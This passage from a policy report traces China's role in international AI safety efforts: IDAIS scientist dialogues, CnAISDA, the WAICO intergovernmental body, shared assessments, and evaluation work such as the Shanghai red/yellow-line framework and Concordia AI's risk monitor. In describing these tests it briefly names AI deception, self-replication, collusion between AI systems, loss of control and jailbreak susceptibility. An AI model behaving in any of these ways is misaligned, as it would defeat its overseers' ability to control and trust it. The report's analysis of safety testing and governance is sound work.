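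Some people close to the process believe the statements had an effect. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, "including China", had used them as a reference in making policies and regulations. Zhang knows Chinese policymaking well, but he also helped start the series, and he did not name a policy. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the Ditchley and Beijing statements as examples of Track 2 texts that "have informed" later official negotiations, but that sentence does not identify a negotiation or a clause.

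The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because most of the shared ideas are older than IDAIS. The State Council's 2017 plan already provided for early warning of AI security problems, and in 2021 the science ministry's expert committee told developers to keep AI always under human control. Chinese officials could have drawn much of the action plan from existing Chinese policy documents.

Chinese ideas may also have influenced the dialogues. At WAIC in July 2024, Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed "yellow lines" as warnings ahead of red lines. Two months later, two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Venice statement, which included early-warning thresholds. They may have brought the idea with them, or the yellow lines and the thresholds may both have come from safety policies that Western AI companies had already published.

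Such arguments also reached Beijing by routes other than IDAIS. Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) credit international forums and publications in general, including the Bletchley summit and the extinction statement, with making AI safety a legitimate subject for Chinese policy. Xue also advises the State Council independently of his participation in IDAIS.

Concordia AI's summary of the action plan contains no minimum share of research spending for safety, no international audit of national rules, and no requirement that developers prove a model safe before release. These gaps are more telling than the shared proposals, because the missing requests were the demanding ones and the most particular to IDAIS. Even where China has acted on a shared idea, the emphasis can differ. A Chinese standards body has issued guidelines on AI emergency response, but Concordia AI's *AI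 Safety in China #23* notes that they mention frontier risks only briefly.

Similar wording can also describe different policies. Premier Li Qiang told WAIC in 2025 that AI should be an international public good, by which he meant that developing countries should have more of it. The Venice group had said that AI *safety* should be an international public good.

The London meeting is the one that most appears to have influenced governments, but the timing alone does not show that it did. A month after the group asked the United States and China to recognise a common threat, the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety, as Chow reported. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that they had begun a dialogue by September. But governments usually spend more than a month preparing a summit, and officials in both capitals could see for themselves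 what the new models could do. The scientists may have helped by showing that Chinese and American experts could agree on a text. Establishing whether they did more would require testimony from the officials who prepared the summit.

### The limits of a consensus

The consensus statements represent only the people who attended and signed them, and do not show what most Chinese AI researchers think. In Venice, the signatories wrote that experts agree AI is likely to surpass human intelligence in the coming decades. Four months later, members of the CISS–Brookings dialogue acknowledged that Chinese experts were still divided about this. The organisers had reason to invite people who already took extreme risks seriously, since a group divided over whether the danger exists could hardly draft measures against it in two days.

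The first four lists of signatories also lack most of the developers whose behaviour would have to change. Nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, OpenAI or Google DeepMind signed. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. Zhou Bowen attended in Shanghai but is not listed as a signatory, although two of his researchers signed. Signatories act as individuals, so when Zhipu AI's chief executive endorsed in Beijing the idea of spending a third of research budgets on safety, this did not commit the company to do so.

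Supporters of the series see a more encouraging precedent in the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War starting in 1957. Gardels makes this comparison and credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties. The earliest of those, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came six years after the first conference, so it may be too soon to judge IDAIS. However, governments could detect many nuclear tests from abroad, and they don't yet have a comparable way to see what a foreign laboratory is training. The Venice group wanted to pay for research on verification for this reason.

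There is little public record of what happens between meetings. The Safe AI Forum stays in touch with its Chinese participants, and Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before London. But the organisers have not published any assessment of whether governments or developers met the requests. The Beijing group promised that future dialogues would add to its list of red lines, but neither the Venice nor the London statement contains a new one. The London forecast about cyberattacks will be easier to check than anything earlier in the series, because it falls due in April 2027.

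## The bodies that speak for China, from the 2025 safety network to the World AI Cooperation Organization

The Chinese scientists who signed the IDAIS statements spoke only for themselves, so foreign governments still had no recognised Chinese partner for talks on AI safety. In February 2025, eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) to fill that role. In July 2026, China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body with much stronger political backing. WAICO's main purpose is to help developing countries obtain and use AI.

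### A preference for the United Nations

China had set out its general position on 18 October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road forum. Chinese officials therefore arrived at the Bletchley summit two weeks later with a programme of their own. In the Initiative, China supported talks within the UN framework on creating an international institution to govern AI, wanted developing countries to have a bigger say, and objected to exclusive groups that hold other countries back. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to two of the Initiative's principles: that each state's sovereignty over AI should be respected, and that AI should be a global public good under the UN framework.

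The UN suits China for practical reasons. China is a permanent member of the Security Council, and no host can exclude it, as some British Conservatives wanted Sunak to do at Bletchley. Developing countries also hold a majority at the UN, and many of them worry more about getting access to AI than about its most extreme risks.

But much of the new work on frontier safety was happening elsewhere. The British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and in May 2024 a group of governments agreed in Seoul to build a network of such institutes. China was not in that group and had no institute of its own.

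### How CnAISDA came about

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and found that the British and American institutes made some of China's best-connected AI experts want one in China. The first public sign came at the BAAI conference in June 2024, during an AI safety panel that included Max Tegmark, the American physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. Several of the Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea of a Chinese institute.

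In July the Communist Party's leadership held its Third Plenum, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years. Its decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", which some observers hoped meant an institute. The party's official explanation suggested otherwise. It named risks to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, almost the same list as in the State Council's 2017 plan. A senior official in Jiangsu province came closer to the scientists' concerns when he called in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

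Several groups then tried to become the national institute. A Shanghai group with a similar name had started in July, and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), led by Zeng Yi, followed in September. Websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the UN, he showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented the network as roughly equivalent to the foreign institutes.

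CnAISDA's Chinese name translates to the exact title on Zeng's slide. Either he knew of an official plan five months before CnAISDA launched, or the founders later adopted a name he was already using. His own institute, Beijing-AISI, did not get the national role. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) notes that neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group is a member of CnAISDA. Zeng does take part as an expert, and his employer, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a member.

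In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten initial members, which included the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but individual Chinese experts joined some sessions. DigiChina reported three private guesses about why China was absent: that its bureaucracy had been slow, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or that Beijing feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. All three could be true, and no public evidence settles the question.

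CnAISDA finally appeared at the Paris summit in February 2025, at a side event hosted by the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Andrew Yao and Xue Lan spoke, as did Wei Liang, a vice president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The official list of side events described the new body as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute".

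### A network instead of an institute

The eight members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. Singer and colleagues were surprised by the last, because it has little to do with AI safety. They thought it might be there to provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or to argue for industrial development among members more concerned with safety.

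Building CnAISDA out of existing organisations, as Canada, France and India had done with their institutes, let the Chinese government avoid choosing among competing groups. CnAISDA also kept the earliest institutes' focus on catastrophic risk, whereas neither France nor India had mentioned the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when they announced their institutes the month before.

| | British institute | American institute | CnAISDA |
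|---|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | November 2023 | November 2023 | February 2025 |
| **Form** | New government body | New government body under the Commerce Department | Network of eight existing institutions |
| **Main work** | Testing models, research, foreign contacts | Testing models, research, foreign contacts | Representing China abroad, advising the government |
| **Resources** | £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff | Government staff and funding | No known staff or budget of its own in 2025 |
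| **Name since 2025** | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | "Association" or "Network" in English; unchanged in Chinese |

The most important difference is that British and American officials test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, while CnAISDA as a body does not, although some of its members do. It therefore has no results of its own to exchange with foreign institutes, and no way to check whether a Chinese company's model is safe.

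CnAISDA's presentation also suggests that it was meant mainly for foreigners. At its launch, its website was only in English, and many of the links did not work. The website gave Tsinghua's address and phone number and named ten experts, but no director. CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues suggest that the difference may have been deliberate, to stress safety abroad and growth at home.

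CnAISDA has government support, but its exact connection to the government is unclear. Fu Ying, who is not listed on its website but became its main public advocate, wrote in the *South China Morning Post* that the government supported it. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng became the first official to confirm this. He runs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. Huo did not name the department responsible, but his appearance fits a guess Singer and colleagues had made a month earlier, that the commission might be the sponsor. If they are right, CnAISDA answers to planners whose main job is economic growth, rather than to the regulators who decide which models may go on sale.

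### What CnAISDA proposed in Paris

At the launch CnAISDA distributed a short text with six proposals for international cooperation:

- make the UN the central platform for AI governance, with AI safety institutes discussing common risks and sharing good practice;
- work together against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals;
- have scientists and governments agree where the red lines lie, with thresholds that give early warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humans";
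- share information on safety standards and rules among researchers, companies and governments;
- build international networks for safety research, with expert panels to identify and assess global risks;
- help countries with less AI to build their own capacity, including platforms for safety testing.

The text reflects China's preference for the UN but also includes a role for institutes like those that had met in San Francisco without China. CnAISDA's members also wanted the international community to stay informed about the most advanced systems and be able to curb the spread and use of dangerous models. If governments acted on this, Chinese developers would have to accept foreign scrutiny too. But the text does not specify who would decide whether a model was dangerous.

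The proposal on thresholds resembles the statement that Yao and others had signed at the IDAIS meeting in Venice five months earlier. But CnAISDA left out the safety case that the Venice group wanted from developers of models above the thresholds. The Chinese version is weaker still because its wording is about early warning (预警) of systems that may bring catastrophic or existential risks, and it does not mention thresholds. A Chinese official could therefore accept that wording without agreeing to measure any model against a limit.

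Fu used the occasion to defend open-source AI, a field in which many of the leading developers are Chinese. Bengio had warned that releasing increasingly powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. In her article, Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency also makes problems easier to find. Both may be right, since researchers can study an open-weight model more closely than a closed one, but its developer cannot recall it. Fu and Bengio have both signed IDAIS statements, so both take extreme risks seriously, though Fu's position also suits Chinese industry.

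### The Entity Listing of BAAI

In March 2025, a month after the launch in Paris, the US government put BAAI on the Entity List. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three researchers as the Carnegie study of CnAISDA, an American may still attend a BAAI conference or sign a statement with its staff, as with earlier listings. The boundary is less clear for technical work, because the listing also covers transfers of technology. An American laboratory that helped BAAI test a model might be handing over controlled technology, so a cautious university lawyer would probably advise against helping.

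Before the listing, BAAI was one of the most useful Chinese partners for foreigners. Its 2023 conference included a day on safety, and it co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting. It signed the 2025 call for red lines after the listing, so it can still join public statements. But the listing discourages new joint projects, and that loss is harder to see.

Other countries have more room to cooperate. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations. But US partners mattered most for CnAISDA because the leading American companies build the foreign models that Chinese experts would most want to discuss. The US government was also showing less interest in safety at the time.

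Removal from US blacklists has since become a regular Chinese request. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that their Chinese contacts made this request more often than any other, usually on behalf of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. The contacts described removal as an easy way for Washington to show goodwill, but an American official who believes that a listed organisation helps the Chinese military would see removing it as a serious concession.

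### CnAISDA's first public year

CnAISDA held its first large public event after Paris at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025. The event was a three-hour plenary on development and safety, the first main session at WAIC devoted explicitly to AI safety. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could be misused for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered his warning significant because CAICT evaluates models, writes standards and advises the industry ministry. CnAISDA also lent its name to an updated set of voluntary company commitments that CAICT manages.

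Chinese and foreign speakers on its panels discussed how countries could verify an agreement and what might go wrong when many AI agents interact. According to AI Frontiers, many people in the audience were probably hearing these ideas for the first time. The panels were a modest achievement for a national body, but they brought subjects from closed scientific meetings to a much larger Chinese audience.

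After the conference, CnAISDA still had no known staff, budget or Chinese website. A year later, at WAIC 2026, it appeared in workshops and policy discussions alongside Shanghai AI Laboratory, I-AIIG, Beijing-AISI researchers and the standards bodies. The other organisations brought test results, benchmarks and draft standards, while CnAISDA's contribution was harder to separate from that of its members.

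### WAIC from trade fair to state occasion

WAIC began as a mainly domestic technology fair and became the place where China announces its AI diplomacy. Premier Li Qiang, the country's second-ranked official, opened the 2024 conference and was the first person of his rank to attend. That year WAIC issued a Shanghai Declaration, which the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* describes as covering development, safety, governance, public participation and quality of life. Yao used much stronger language on stage, saying that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated" by a species of our own making.

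Li spoke again in July 2025. The organisers did not publish his full remarks, but Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall, found his main messages very similar to the year before: aid to developing countries, a balance between development and safety, and human control of AI. Safety became more prominent on the official programme, with its own plenary, but the number of smaller sessions on safety and governance hardly changed, from 15 in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

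Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, stood out among the 2025 speakers because he had briefed the party's Politburo on AI that April, at a study session whose official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". He had not previously spoken in public about frontier safety. At WAIC he said that once AI directs its own training, it will develop faster and could go beyond what people can predict or control. His speech does not reveal what he told the Politburo, but China's top leaders had at least chosen an adviser who took loss of control seriously.

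WAIC also released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, with 13 proposals. Besides the risk assessments and emergency measures that IDAIS participants had also wanted, it includes:

- more money for research on interpretability, or how an AI system arrives at its outputs;
- ways to trace the misuse of AI;
- safety guidelines for open-source communities;
- an early start for two UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

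The plan's weakness is that nobody has to carry it out. The conference, not the central government, issued it, and no ministry publicly took responsibility for any of the 13 proposals.

The more consequential of the two announcements in 2025 came on 26 July, when Li used his opening speech to propose a world organisation for AI cooperation, with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. It would support joint innovation, narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and coordinate governance. At a ministerial meeting China held with more than 30 countries and international organisations, Ma Zhaoxu, a vice minister of foreign affairs, invited other governments to help design the new body. The published account of that meeting focused on the gap between rich and poor countries, with little on safety.

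Xi took up the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that November. By June 2026 the government was stepping up preparations, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 17 July Xi opened WAIC himself for the first time. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand attended, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres.

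Specialists were most interested in Xi's use of the phrase "loss of control" (失控) in his speech. Chinese leaders had long called for "controllable" AI, but Rebecca Arcesati, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was Xi's first known reference to the danger of losing control of AI specifically. In January he had applied the phrase to future technologies in general.

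Specialists disagree about how much this means. Paul Triolo, an American analyst who attended, called the reference groundbreaking and heard a leading safety researcher joke that he could have written Xi's safety comments himself. Arcesati was not convinced that China's leaders were worried about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. She pointed to an essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before, which treated human control more broadly as preserving human judgement and power. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered a different explanation, that safety seemed distant to Chinese leaders while their models lagged. Now that the models are near the frontier, she argued, engaging with shared concerns helps China look like a credible leader.

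Alvin Graylin was even more doubtful, although he wrote alongside Triolo. His contacts close to the regulators still understood safety mainly as information control, and loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese laboratories. Graylin and Triolo were partly describing different people, since Triolo had spent his time with evaluators and researchers. A president's speech can change what regulators do, but usually not within the few days in which these observers were writing.

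### WAICO's members and tasks

On 16 July, the day before Xi spoke, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that it is not part of the UN. In 2023 China had wanted talks on an AI institution to take place within the UN framework, but it created WAICO outside that framework, with the UN Secretary-General in the audience.

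On 31 July, five more countries (Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam) signed at a meeting described in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC lists 37 members in all.

| Region, as SESEC groups them | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 16 | China, Russia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Pakistan, Vietnam |
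| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

By November the Chinese government put the number at 38. The list of 37 includes no major Western democracy, and it also leaves out India and Japan. Thailand's prime minister came to the conference, but Thailand is not on the list. Kenya is the only country on it that was also one of the ten founders of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. So few of the governments that test frontier models have joined China in WAICO, and China has by far the most frontier developers of any member.

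A Council will make WAICO's decisions and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council can admit observers, including states that have not joined, and can create working groups. WAICO's three priorities are to train people and share technology so that developing countries benefit from AI, to match countries that need AI applications with those that can supply them, and to support the UN's work on development and AI governance. Xi also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

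Safety is one of WAICO's aims but is not central to its work. Under the founding agreement, AI should develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of communications authorities in former Soviet states, lists promoting safe and ethical AI among the objectives, after wider access to the technology. None of the three priorities is about testing models or preventing catastrophic misuse.

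The chair's statement from WAIC shows the same division. Four of its 15 points deal with security risks. One calls for leading AI companies to develop frontier models prudently and equip them with guardrails, and another calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide. The closing paragraph on WAICO mentions none of this and describes the new body as a way to help Global South countries catch up.

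### Has WAICO displaced CnAISDA?

Some developments make it look as though WAICO has pushed CnAISDA aside. Li proposed WAICO on the day of CnAISDA's plenary in 2025. A year later, WAICO had a founding treaty, a headquarters city, dozens of member states and the president's personal support, while CnAISDA did not appear in the chair's statement. AI Frontiers had already concluded in 2025 that frontier safety was a lower priority for China, at home and abroad, than AI development and economic growth.

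But the two bodies serve different purposes. States join WAICO, and their ministers will discuss training and technology. CnAISDA exists so that Chinese experts can talk to foreign AI safety institutes about dangerous models, and very few of WAICO's members have such an institute. A British or Singaporean official who wanted to compare ways of testing for biological risk would gain little from a seat at WAICO. Before Li made his proposal, CnAISDA lacked the staff and technical results of its own that it needed to do this work well.

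The network's own members may be stronger competition. Triolo argues in Graylin and colleagues that "Where is China's AI Safety Institute?" was the wrong question. He describes a division of labour in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for evaluating models, while Tsinghua and Zeng's Beijing-AISI work out which risks to evaluate and how to govern them. Foreigners can approach those organisations directly. Triolo also acknowledges that there is little public evidence that any member of the network can demand access to a private company's model before release. Shanghai AI Laboratory also builds models itself, so it would be judging competitors.

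The charge of displacement is therefore fair with regard to political attention but not function. So far WAICO has announced no working group on safety standards. If its Council set one up and China sent its evaluators there, the charge would become more serious, because discussions of testing would move to a body that the United States, Britain and Japan have not joined.

### Public good or instrument of rivalry

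Chinese officials present WAICO as a way to make AI an international public good, an argument that starts from a real imbalance. A November 2026 commentary in *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that AI was advancing quickly while its governance remained fragmented, with developing countries badly under-represented. Guterres made a similar case in Shanghai, where, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. His support matters because WAICO might have looked like a challenge to the UN.

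WAICO also seems to offer what many governments want. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Graylin, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building capacity. Guterres was promoting a UN fund for skills, data and affordable computing power, which overlaps heavily with WAICO's programme. It is hard to blame China alone for putting development ahead of safety when so many other governments did the same.

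"Public good" is a generous description, though, if it is meant in the economists' sense, as the Venice group used it. The five thousand training places will go to particular people from particular countries, which makes them closer to foreign aid. Such aid can be valuable and still serve the donor. Xue Lan had applied the phrase to AI *safety* in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting, in a paper by several Chinese institutions whose drafting he led.

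Critics see the aid as a way to gain influence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that China was using WAICO to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to steer developing countries towards Chinese models and hardware. bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) took the same view of Xi's speech. A country that trains its engineers on Chinese systems and builds its public services on them will find it expensive to change suppliers. It may also adopt Chinese technical standards without voting on them. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether its members will have a real choice.

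Schaefer doubted that this would work easily, since China's earlier organisations for governing technology have not been very successful. She wanted a broader range of countries to sign before she would believe that WAICO was gaining ground. The eight countries that joined soon afterwards only partly meet that condition, since they included Georgia and Vietnam, which have their own ties with the West, but also Iran and Sudan.

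WAICO's effect on AI safety depends on whether it promotes better testing of Chinese models as well as wider use of them. CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, a collection of comments from a European institute of Asian studies, mentions research in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. These models are cheap and are spreading quickly regardless of WAICO. If WAICO persuaded their developers to test them more rigorously, people in countries outside it would benefit too, but if it only speeds up adoption, more people will be using systems with weak safeguards.

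Graylin agrees with the critics about China's motive and with the supporters about the content of the programme. He recommends that Western governments ask for observer status, join technical work on evaluation standards and try to connect WAICO's projects with the proposed UN fund. This would test China's claim that WAICO is open to all, while committing those governments to less than membership would. It carries some risk, because observers would lend respectability to standards they did not control. A week after the conference, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) also discussed possible US–China cooperation through WAICO in a podcast, *From Shanghai to the World* (2026).

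Neither side can yet point to anything WAICO has done. China's legislature approved the founding agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first member to ratify it. Three days later a Foreign Ministry spokesman, quoted by the business news outlet Yicai, was still talking about getting the organisation into operation. He described its focus as practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South.

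## Shared reports, model evaluations and company commitments

Chinese experts were working with foreigners on the technical side of AI safety before WAICO existed. They advised on international assessments of the evidence and published research on dangerous model behaviour, and Chinese companies signed commitments on testing. Assessments give governments a common account of the facts, and others can check test results. Commitments are useful mainly if companies later publish enough for outsiders to tell whether they were kept.

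### Advisers, writers and panel members

Chinese experts have worked on the International AI Safety Report in several roles. For the first edition, in January 2025, Zeng Yi was China's nominee on the expert advisory panel, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. Yao, Zhang and Ng kept those roles in the February 2026 edition, and China again nominated a panel member.

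Governments and international organisations nominate the panel members, who comment on drafts. Bengio and colleagues describe this contribution as "technical feedback only". Senior advisers also review the text, but as individual researchers. The writers decide what goes in, and the chair has ultimate responsibility. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and neither the report nor the panel endorses any regulatory approach. Nominating a panel member did not commit Beijing to accepting a finding about loss of control or to regulating because of it.

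The 2026 edition does not list the United States as a nominating country, though many of the writers work there. Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none was from mainland China. Chinese scientists therefore helped assess the risks of frontier AI without formal comments from the companies that build China's models.

The Singapore Consensus sets priorities for AI safety research. It came out of an April 2025 conference of more than 100 people in Singapore, including researchers from leading American and Chinese institutions. They divided safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. They also looked for topics on which rivals could share work without giving away an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information. Xue Lan and Zhang were on the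 planning committee.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) names four people from Chinese institutions on its steering committee: Xue, Zhang, Yao and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Chris Meserole, who helped start the CISS–Brookings dialogue, is also on the committee, now representing the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The new edition adds principles for running AI systems, including that people should be able to interrupt those systems.

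On 12 February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, two of whom are Chinese. Members serve in a personal capacity and are to write an annual scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, Song Haitao runs an AI institute at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and has worked on standards for robots, while Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud business and now directs a provincial research laboratory. Both are mainly interested in applying AI and building capacity, although Wang signed a 2024 declaration that urged cooperation on safety risks.

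The Chinese scientists best known abroad for warning about catastrophe have therefore worked mostly on reports produced outside the UN, although their government prefers to work through the UN. The US government objected to the UN panel altogether, calling it "a significant overreach of the UN mandate and competence".

| Assessment | People from Chinese institutions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | One government nominee per edition | Comments on drafts |
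| | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | Senior advisers |
| | Kwan Yee Ng | Writer |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin | Planning committee |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin, Andrew Yao, Brian Tse | Steering committee |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Song Haitao, Wang Jian | Panel members in a personal capacity |

### More papers from more groups

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month in the six months to spring 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. In the 2026 edition of its report, it counted about 36 papers for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

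On these figures, output almost quadrupled in two years. The comparison is rough, because 57 is the count for one month and 15 is a monthly average over six months. Concordia AI's 2024 count included only papers that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors and dealt with large models or AI for science. It left out papers on military AI and on protecting AI systems from theft or attack. AI research of every kind was also expanding, so the figures do not show that Chinese researchers devote a larger share of their work to safety.

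Concordia AI counted 11 key research groups in 2024 and 28 in 2026, 20 of them at universities. Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about a tenth of the papers. In 2024 a group qualified if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three safety papers. If Concordia AI kept that rule, some of the increase came simply from growth in publishing, which brings more groups up to three papers. Still, the increase is stronger evidence than the open letters are that concern has spread beyond a few famous professors.

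Independent researchers have benefited less. Nick Corvino, who writes about Chinese AI, said they had "basically no money". Charitable funding is scarce, and foreign non-profits must register an office or work through a Chinese partner to fund anything in China. Researchers who want a stable career in safety therefore have good reason to join a university, a state-backed laboratory or a company.

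Chinese and foreign researchers do some of the research together. Tse co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which examines how developers should identify, analyse and reduce the risks of frontier models. Another Concordia AI researcher, Duan Yawen, worked with foreign colleagues on an index of the safety features of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026.

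Joint testing is much rarer. Singapore's red-teaming work with BAAI appears to have been part of a challenge in late 2024, in which people from nine Asian countries, including China, looked for cultural stereotypes in four large language models. The challenge did not address catastrophic risk, but the testers had to agree on what to ask and how to score the answers, as they would when testing a model together for biological or cyber misuse.

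### The Shanghai framework and the risk monitor

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. It turns Zhou Bowen's idea of red and yellow lines into rules for developers. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone and needs only routine monitoring. If a model is between the two lines, its developer should strengthen safeguards and control how people use it. If it is above the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

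The laboratory then tested recent models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, AI that improves AI without supervision, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks or for improving AI without supervision.

The Shanghai framework, which is voluntary, closely resembles Western companies' safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American model evaluator METR, found that three such policies included tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities, conditions for halting work, and plans to explore outside oversight. Chinese and foreign evaluators could therefore compare their thresholds fairly easily.

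In late 2025, Concordia AI launched a risk monitor that tracks models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers over time. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks, biological risk, chemical risk and loss of control. Concordia AI uses benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, to measure how capable each model is in a dangerous field and how safely it behaves. It combines the two results in a Risk Index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards.

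*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presented the first findings, which covered the previous year. The record index had risen by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The comparison, published by a Beijing organisation, favoured American companies. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed consistently low, while models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax rose sharply and then fell in cyberattacks.

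In the results for the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse had improved, but safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia AI launched a second version of the monitor in Shanghai on 19 July. In August it reported in its publication *AI Safety in China* that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The 2025 percentages track the highest index any model had reached so far, which can never fall, so they do not describe a typical model. A 50% increase in the index does not mean that a disaster has become 50% more likely. Some of the severalfold rise in 2026 may come from the new version of the monitor, if its tests or scoring changed.

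### Who tests Chinese models

State institutes run their own tests but reveal little about individual products. In July 2025 CAICT published assessments of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Jeffrey Ding, who translated a later CAICT report in his newsletter ChinAI, found that the institute had anonymised most of its results, so foreign users often could not tell which Chinese models were dangerous.

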